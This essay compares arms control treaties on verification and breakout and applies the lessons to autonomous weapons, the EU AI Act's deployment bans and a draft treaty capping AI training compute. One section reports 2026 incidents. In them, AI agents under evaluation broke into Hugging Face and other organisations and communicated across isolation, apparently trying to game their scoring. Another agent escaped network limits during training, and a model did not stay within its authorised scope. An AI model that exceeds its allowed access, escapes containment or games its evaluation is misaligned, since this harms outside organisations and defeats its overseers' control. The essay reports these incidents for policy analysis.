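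## How the treaties compare on verification, breakout and compliance

Iran says it need not accept full monitoring of its nuclear sites while it is under threat of attack. Other governments have also worried about what inspectors might learn, and political scientists who compare many agreements think this concern affects which weapons governments agree to limit at all. Arms control agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

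### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rivals who both arm often end up much poorer and no safer than before, so an agreement could save both of them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who check compliance may also see things that would help their own government in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that means to comply can prove it by allowing inspections.

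Their model has one state that might arm and another that might respond with weapons or war. With Arvia and Belland in these roles, and leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal deters cheating if

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that Arvia's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that Belland detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the most that Belland can offer Arvia for keeping the deal, G is what Arvia gains from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose s is 10 per cent, G is 60, k is 1 and R is 10. Arvia's expected gain from success, minus the cost of trying, is then 5, and d must be at least 44 per cent to deter it from cheating. If satellites detect cheating only 20 per cent of the time, the deal also needs inspectors to raise the chance of detection.

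Inspectors thorough enough to have a 44 per cent chance of detection may also find the gaps in Arvia's air defences. Suppose that above a 50 per cent chance, Belland would know enough to gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal. A deal is still possible between 44 and 50 per cent. If the threshold were 40 per cent instead, no level of inspection would suit both countries.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, even if Arvia could arm quickly and Belland could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the rule that a ban protects its parties only when breakout takes longer than detection and response. They reason that Belland would be just as slow without a treaty, so the treaty leaves it no worse off. That holds only if joining does not slow Belland down, and a country that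 scraps missiles or closes factories under a treaty responds more slowly than one that never joined.

The trade-off also depends on which stage of weapon-making a treaty bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning this material into a weapon. Production takes a long time and a few large plants. Assembly is small and quick, could happen at many military bases, and resembles work on conventional explosives, so a ban on it would need inspectors in far more secret places. Limits also need closer monitoring when the permitted number is low, because a few hidden bombs matter much more if each side has promised to keep none than if each may keep a hundred. If a treaty bans every missile of a type, a single sighting proves a violation, but each undetected missile is also more dangerous.

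Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to places or offices tied to Saddam Hussein's own safety. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while Washington was backing his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This goes too far, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but the evidence about why he resisted inspectors is strong.

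Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that spies would report any large breach of the limits. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts could fill new divisions and civilian factories could build bombers. Britain did not want inspectors to see that some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", because it feared that France, which it had promised to defend, would doubt the promise.

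In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty worked with narrower inspections. For example, a sensor at one factory's gate could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without exposing the design of the permitted missiles.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In her later book, from 2026, Vaynman adds a political cause, arguing that hostile governments are more willing to try a heavily monitored agreement when upheaval in a rival's politics makes them less sure that it would cheat. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's troubles at home while Americans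 debated what Gorbachev wanted. The new inspection methods arrived at the same time as the political change, so one cannot tell from the missile treaty which mattered more.

### Twenty-four technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit than others. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and scored each on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, based on their appearance, manufacture, deployment and speed of conversion from one to the other. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Widespread use makes inspection riskier because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the treaty. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases, divided into four groups.

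| Telling military from civilian | Range of uses | Cases | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology in 1957–1970 | Limits with several kinds of monitoring |
| Hard | Narrow | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some limits, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Easy | Wide | 16, including warships, aircraft and explosives | Many limits, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
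| Hard | Wide | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost none; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception |

Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside, but inspecting it reveals little about anything else, because it has few uses and is separate from other industries and military forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. Inspections helped convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

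Space technology moved from the group easiest to control by treaty to the hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons fairly well. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to cover the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to tell weapons from other spacecraft could reveal too much about American forces and industry.

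Vaynman and Volpe use the treatment of Germany after the First World War to show what policing arms production involves. The Treaty of Versailles limited the manufacture of arms, and Allied inspectors had to look for it among 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. They were told to separate general machinery from machines meant specially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines did both jobs. The firm Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway work. Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay reparations, and it kept most of its machine tools. The inspectors therefore had to return repeatedly and without warning, which only a defeated country would have accepted.

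Coe and Vaynman judge the same inspections more favourably. British officials worried in the 1920s about losing sight of German forces as the inspectors withdrew, and French officials conceded that the supervision had worked. Both accounts can be true if the inspectors restrained production while they were present but left the means of production in place. The inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler announced Germany's rearmament in 1935.

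The two-scale scheme has trouble explaining why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Chemicals and biotechnology since 1953 get identical scores, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the chemical industry was mature and already used to government inspectors, while biotechnology firms had newer secrets to protect. This is plausible for the talks that collapsed in 2001 but not for the original 1972 treaty, because by their own account commercial genetic engineering began to take off only after a discovery in 1973. For the 1972 treaty, they instead argue that the United States saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

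The rockets case also has more than one possible explanation. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to the rockets, since military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both causes may have contributed, but one agreement is not enough to confirm both explanations.

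Vaynman and Volpe judged both the scales and the results themselves, so hindsight may have influenced their scoring. They also leave out components such as semiconductors, which is reasonable because states have hardly tried to limit them, and including them would have made the theory look stronger. Most importantly, the study explains which agreements states reach and how they monitor them, but not whether states comply. The Ottawa Convention on landmines counts as strong support for the theory because it relies on the parties' own reports, regardless of whether they gave up their mines.

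### Who keeps rules on use

The political scientist James Morrow compiled the best-known data on compliance with wartime rules. He rated how well each side in wars between states from 1900 to 1991 kept nine kinds of rule, including those on gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. The strongest pattern was that each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Armies complied better with the rule against gas, whose use commanders could control, than with rules that a single soldier could break, such as those on prisoners and civilians.

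This matches the record of the Geneva Protocol, under which the great powers did not use gas on one another but used it on countries that could not retaliate. Reciprocity on gas is hard to interpret, though, because many of the states in these wars had no gas and would have kept the rule without any treaty. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, however, found that in wars from 1900 to 2003, states that had signed the conventions protecting civilians killed no fewer civilians deliberately than other states did. Civilians usually cannot retaliate, so this is consistent with Morrow's result.

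Scharre and Lamberth draw their conclusions from historical cases, without statistics. They build on six criteria by Sean Watts and eight factors by Rebecca Crootof. Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important influence on whether a ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth sort the influences into two groups, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, meaning the injuries it causes, the civilians it endangers or the instability it creates. Feasibility covers how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether others can check compliance, and how many countries must agree.

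Whether armed forces can obey a rule matters most for bans on use because these, unlike bans on possession, must be followed in the middle of a battle. Before 1939 the rules required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up concealment, its only protection, and the restraint did not last.

### Warning and failure

The table covers treaties that are or were in force. For each one, it shows the first sign of a violation that other states could expect to see and how much time they would then have before the violator had the banned capability. The times are rough estimates based on each treaty's history.

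| Treaty | First observable sign | Time left to respond | How it failed, where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Gas casualties | None | Italy and Iraq gassed enemies who could not reply in kind |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Ships or inspectors reporting a base | Months | No known case of stationed weapons |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | A launch, or a satellite's odd behaviour | Minutes after launch | No confirmed violation; the superpowers read it as allowing partial orbits |
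| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Missing material or an undeclared plant | A week to a year or more, depending on the material held | North Korea withdrew and tested a bomb |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Construction work at sea | Months | No known violation |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | An outbreak, a defector or strange purchases | Months, if factories wait for an order | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
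| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Radar construction or a field test | Years for large radars | The Soviet Union built a banned radar; the United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | A flight test or one banned missile | Usually years | Russia very probably broke it; the United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Samples that contradict a declaration, or an attack | None, if an attack comes first | Syria hid sarin and used it |
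| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | Eye injuries | None | No known use |
| Amended mines protocol, 1996 | Injuries or unmarked minefields | None | Armies laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | New factories or freshly laid mines | Two or three years for a large stock, far less for improvised mines | Five states withdrew; Ukraine used mines |
| New START, 2011 | An extra warhead found by inspectors | Days for bombers, a year or more for silos | Russia stopped inspections, then the treaty expired |

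Treaties that gave long warning usually ended openly, when a party withdrew or let them lapse. The Biological Weapons Convention is the main exception, because warning began only with evidence of a violation, which almost nobody could collect. Warning is also useless if governments do not act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is slow to denounce violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The slow American disclosures about Russia's 9M729 missile give this argument some support. However, the United States raised the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths within a year and still could not send investigators.

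### The banned activity or the weapon's value

States may have accepted stricter bans on weapons they wanted less, so the table alone does not show that bans on use are the weakest. The protocols on gas and blinding lasers both let states keep the weapon, yet armies have openly used only gas. That difference must have a cause other than whether the treaty bans use or possession, and it is probably the laser's small military value. The Biological Weapons Convention placed the same duties on the United States, which thought biological weapons nearly useless, and the Soviet Union, which did not.

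To isolate the effect of which activity a treaty bans, a researcher would need to compare the same weapon under different bans at the same time. Landmines come closest, because since the late 1990s some states have accepted only rules on use while others have given up possession. The states that gave up possession have mostly stopped laying mines. But states chose which rules to accept, so the weapon's military value to each state may explain some of the difference. States with long hostile borders tended to stay out of the Ottawa Convention, and five members left when they came to fear Russia. Military value cannot explain the wait that Finland and Poland now face to rebuild their stocks.

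Gas can be compared over time, because a 1925 treaty banned only its use and a 1993 treaty banned every stage from development to use. By 1993, armies had nuclear weapons and better protective clothing, and the Cold War had ended. Any of these changes could have made gas easier to give up. The 1993 treaty also introduced inspections, so its effect could come from those or from the wider ban.

Violations of some bans are also easier to detect than violations of others. Suppose 100 states accept a ban on using a weapon, another 100 accept a ban on possessing it, and ten in each group cheat. If outsiders learn of 90 per cent of the attacks but only 20 per cent of the hidden stocks, they will record nine violations of the ban on use and two of the ban on possession. The ban on use will look much weaker, although states broke both equally often.

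## Bans on the use or deployment of AI systems

When an army uses gas, the victims' injuries are evidence that it broke the ban on chemical weapons. A missile does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer chose the target, so the victims of an autonomous weapon may never learn that a machine selected them. Governments have nevertheless spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing how far machines should be allowed to choose targets. The European Union has banned the sale and use of several kinds of mainly civilian AI.

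### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict landmines and ban the use of blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). A group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017, and from 2024 to 2026 it drafted possible elements of an agreement.

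The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person described the target in advance. The definition therefore includes a munition that circles over a battlefield and dives at any radar matching a stored profile, but not a drone that only its pilot can aim. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, a drone that can either select its own targets or be aimed by a pilot seems to count even while the pilot is aiming it.

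Most of the draft's rules, however, concerned how armies use these weapons. Armies were not to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, use any autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit, or aim one at civilians. International humanitarian law already forbids nearly all of this with any weapon. States were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures, much as parties to the Ottawa Convention may keep mines to train deminers.

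The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the passage on manufacturing. On 3 September 2026 he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it implied a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Diplomats in 1925 had also ended up with a rule on use alone, but their obstacle was that they could not tell a gas factory from a dye works.

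The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Ottawa Convention. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

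### How much control is enough

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It recommended limiting the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and having a way to switch the weapon off in time. A commander might meet these terms by marking out an area, setting a time limit and launching the weapon, without seeing the targets it chose.

Türkiye accepted the group's final report on roughly that understanding. It told the other delegations that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia said that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September,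 but its parties had not agreed on what the central requirement means.

The report went to the Convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. At least 50 countries, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel had indicated they would oppose such rules, and the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

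Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but states have not promised to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted it as a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

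Those states could leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. That treaty would probably be stricter, but the United States, Russia and Israel, three of the countries already developing such weapons, would probably not join.

### Why outsiders could not check a rule on human control

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead as one that does not. An inspector might find the approval step turned on, and the army could turn it off the next day. The army has a reason to do so, because an enemy can jam the radio link between drone and pilot, and a drone that picks its own target does not need the link.

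Evidence from the battlefield would not settle the matter either. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Suppose Arvia has promised that a person will approve every strike. If one operator supervises 40 drones and each drone finds a possible target every two minutes, the operator has three seconds for each decision, without breaks. Arvia's records would show a human approval for every strike, although the operator could not have examined the targets. Belland might become suspicious if all 40 drones struck within ten seconds, but that would not prove a breach, because an officer can approve a whole salvo with one order.

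This uncertainty weakens the threat of retaliation, which did the most to keep the great powers from using gas on one another. Belland cannot retaliate for a violation it does not recognise, and it may retaliate for one that never happened. The Washington sub-committee of 1922 had the same worry about gas, but chemists can at least identify mustard gas in a soil sample.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, suggested a partial way to verify human control of attacks in 2013. An army would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack, keep the recording secret, and publish only a short code computed from it. If another state challenged the attack, the army would hand over the recording, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the file had not been altered. The method would stop an army from inventing a human decision after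 an accusation, but not from recording a false approval at the time or leaving out attacks that nobody else knew about.

The December draft has no procedure of this kind. It calls for states to review the legality of their own weapons, encourages them to share how they do so, and leaves each state to investigate possible violations through its internal mechanisms. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to check, because it concerns the weapon's design as well as its use. A government that captured an intact drone might find human figures among its stored target profiles, but it could learn much less about whether a soldier had approved the drone's last attack.

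### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments then announced that the leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement is a political commitment, with no definitions, inspections or complaints procedure.

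The Lima statement leaves room for extensive use of AI because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Under the Lima wording, software could analyse the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and rank the possible replies, while a president still made the final choice. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that, so the president would have little time to question the analysis.

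On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was useful because he had grounds for doubting the machine and the authority to act on them. A government could keep a human decision-maker but remove those grounds and that authority.

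Outsiders could not check the Lima promise without access to both countries' most secret systems. But both governments have a strong reason to keep it, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. A government might still be tempted to automate launch decisions if it feared that an enemy would kill its leaders before they could give an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on launch orders in that case, though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to act.

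### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that bans AI systems at the stage of deployment. Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. For most of the practices it lists, it prohibits three acts:

- placing a system on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time;
- putting it into service, which means supplying it for first use to a customer or "for own use";
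- using it.

The table lists the original bans and their main limits.

| Banned practice | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to disproportionate treatment, or to treatment in an unrelated context |
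| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras for recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data remains legal |
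| Live face recognition by police in public places | Only use is banned, with exceptions for certain searches, imminent threats and serious crimes |

The last ban, like the 1925 Geneva Protocol, prohibits use but not possession. A police force may buy and install a live face-recognition system and train its officers on it, provided that it uses the system only under the exceptions. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand, but in an urgent case the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

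The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. It also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Suppose a company builds software that reads emotions from faces. It may train and test the software in its laboratory, but it breaks the law if it sells the software to a call centre for monitoring staff or uses it to monitor its own staff. The exemption for testing does not cover trials in real-world conditions, so the company could not rely on it to try a prototype in a working school.

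An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, adds bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These bans raise the dual-use problem again, because many image generators are general tools that people can use for legitimate or abusive purposes. A rule limited to systems built for abuse would miss much of the harm, while a wider rule requires regulators to judge whether a general system has adequate safeguards.

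Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No arms control treaty has comparable penalties, because no authority above its parties could impose them. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

### The case for waiting until deployment

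Deployment bans of this kind apply to the activity that hurts people, such as scoring citizens or watching workers' faces, without restricting the much larger body of research that uses the same methods. Research on how software manipulates people, for example, can be used to protect them. Regulators can also observe products more easily than research projects, because products have customers, are advertised and draw complaints.

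When states agreed to the ABM Treaty, they left laboratory work unrestricted because nobody could verify a ban on it. Computer programs are even easier to hide than laboratory work, so a ban on deploying or using AI systems should attract more parties and cause fewer disputes than a ban on developing them.

Bans on the use or deployment of AI systems rest on the assumption that a system does little harm until someone deploys it. That was a fair assumption about missiles in storage, but in 2026 several AI systems harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them.

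### The Hugging Face intrusion and other test incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, using a model it had not released.

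METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

Anthropic had failures similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

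The companies responded by interrupting work well before deployment. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of its training, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

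Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The table shows how two possible bans would apply to these events. One bars a developer from supplying a dangerous model to outsiders, and the other also bars the developer from using it for its own work. Both exempt testing and training, as the EU's law does.

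| Event in 2026 | What the developer was doing | Ban on release | Ban on release and own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Evaluating an unreleased model | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic's breaches, disclosed July | Testing security skills | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Agent escaping network limits, September | Training | Not covered | Not covered |
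| Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Preparing a product | Covered | Covered |

Article 5 would not have applied to any of them, because hacking is not among the practices it prohibits. Even if it were, the companies could argue that the Act's exemption for testing covered them. That exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as tests held outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on a system's intended purpose. The developers had meant their agents to stay inside a closed environment. Lawyers could argue over whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, but the intrusion would already have happened.

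The GPT-6.1 case is a good argument for keeping a ban on release. Tests revealed a fault, and OpenAI kept the model from the public, which is what such a ban is meant to achieve. A release would have exposed far more people to the model, and a ban on testing would have hidden the fault. But a ban on release would not have protected Hugging Face, which was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI evidently did not think withholding the model was enough either, since it also stopped training and evaluation.

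Those pauses were voluntary. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and its announcements cited no law that required it to stop or let an outsider decide when it could start again.

### Internal use

Deploying an AI system includes putting it into service inside the organisation that made it, which AI developers do on a large scale. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. This figure is the company's own and does not separate models already on sale from unreleased ones, but it means that engineers and AI agents share much of the ordinary work of building the next system.

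Laws differ in how they treat a company's internal use of AI. The phrase "for own use" in the EU AI Act brings a company's internal systems within the Article 5 bans. But one of the Act's recitals suggests that its separate duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But it still requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

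It is also hard to say when a test ends and use begins. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model by having it repair a real bug in the company's software, and an engineer adopts the repair. The test has then also produced useful work for the company. The company could do this a thousand times a day and call it all evaluation, and an inspector would see the same model on the same computers whether the company was testing the model or using it. The argument over the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomblet was similar, because the copy was lawful only if its purpose was defensive.

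The short step from testing to deployment also matters between states. Suppose Arvia and Belland agree not to deploy AI agents that attack power grids, but each may build and test them. Arvia runs its tests on 2 per cent of the chips in a data centre. If it gave the agents the whole centre, it could run about 50 times as many copies, perhaps within hours, without manufacturing or moving anything that Belland's satellites could photograph. The missile treaties allowed stored weapons partly because each side could answer with its own. Belland's agents would neither restore Arvia's ability to detect an attack nor repair Belland's grid.

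A regulator could try to police internal use by inspecting a company's records of who ran which model and for what task. The records would help only if they also covered testing, since the agents that reached Hugging Face were being tested at the time. To prevent a similar intrusion, a rule would have to restrict how developers test a dangerous model or limit the training that produces one.

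## Bans on the development or possession of AI systems

A limit on training would have applied before OpenAI's agents existed, and so before they broke into Hugging Face. The most detailed proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

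### What the 2025 draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore sets numerical limits on training runs and treats any unauthorised run above them as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The INF Treaty similarly avoided questions of purpose by banning missiles of a certain range whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

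The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to adjust a model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap that low because they expect better methods to make models trained at the cap more capable each year.

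Hardware is measured in H100s, AI chips made by the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | How others would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Inspectors, cameras and power readings at declared sites |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Inspectors read the code and data, and may admit only techniques on an approved list |
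| Further training of models older than the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | As above |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared sites | Registers every 90 days, sales records, satellites, informants |
| Making AI chips | Allowed if inspectors can track each chip | Monitoring of factories and of chips until installation |
| Research on more capable general models, more efficient training or better AI chips | Restricted, and in part banned | Interviews, resident auditors, informants |

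A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the other.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The time a training run needs follows from the hardware:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that chips are in use half the time.

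| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach the cap in two years, not four, because they count operations in a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. By either estimate, breaking the rule with an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would take years.

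The largest data centres, however, could leave little time to respond to a violation. Suppose Arvia has 100,000 chips under inspection, sends the inspectors home and starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Belland learns of this within the hour but has only 23 days to respond before the run finishes. The draft's dispute procedure gives Arvia 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and sanctions would take far longer to have an effect. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year.

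Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would scrap the chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a state would then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also end the use of existing AI, and they expect monitoring and a firm response to make up for the shorter warning. The draft still includes some rules to slow a breakout. The Council could cap yearly chip production, much as New START capped empty launchers. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. No treaty in force demands anything comparable of a departing member. A state determined to leave might also refuse.

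### Finding the chips and watching them

Others get no warning of a secret training run unless they can find the hardware. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and need transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. The draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but allows up to two years for finding the smallest ones.

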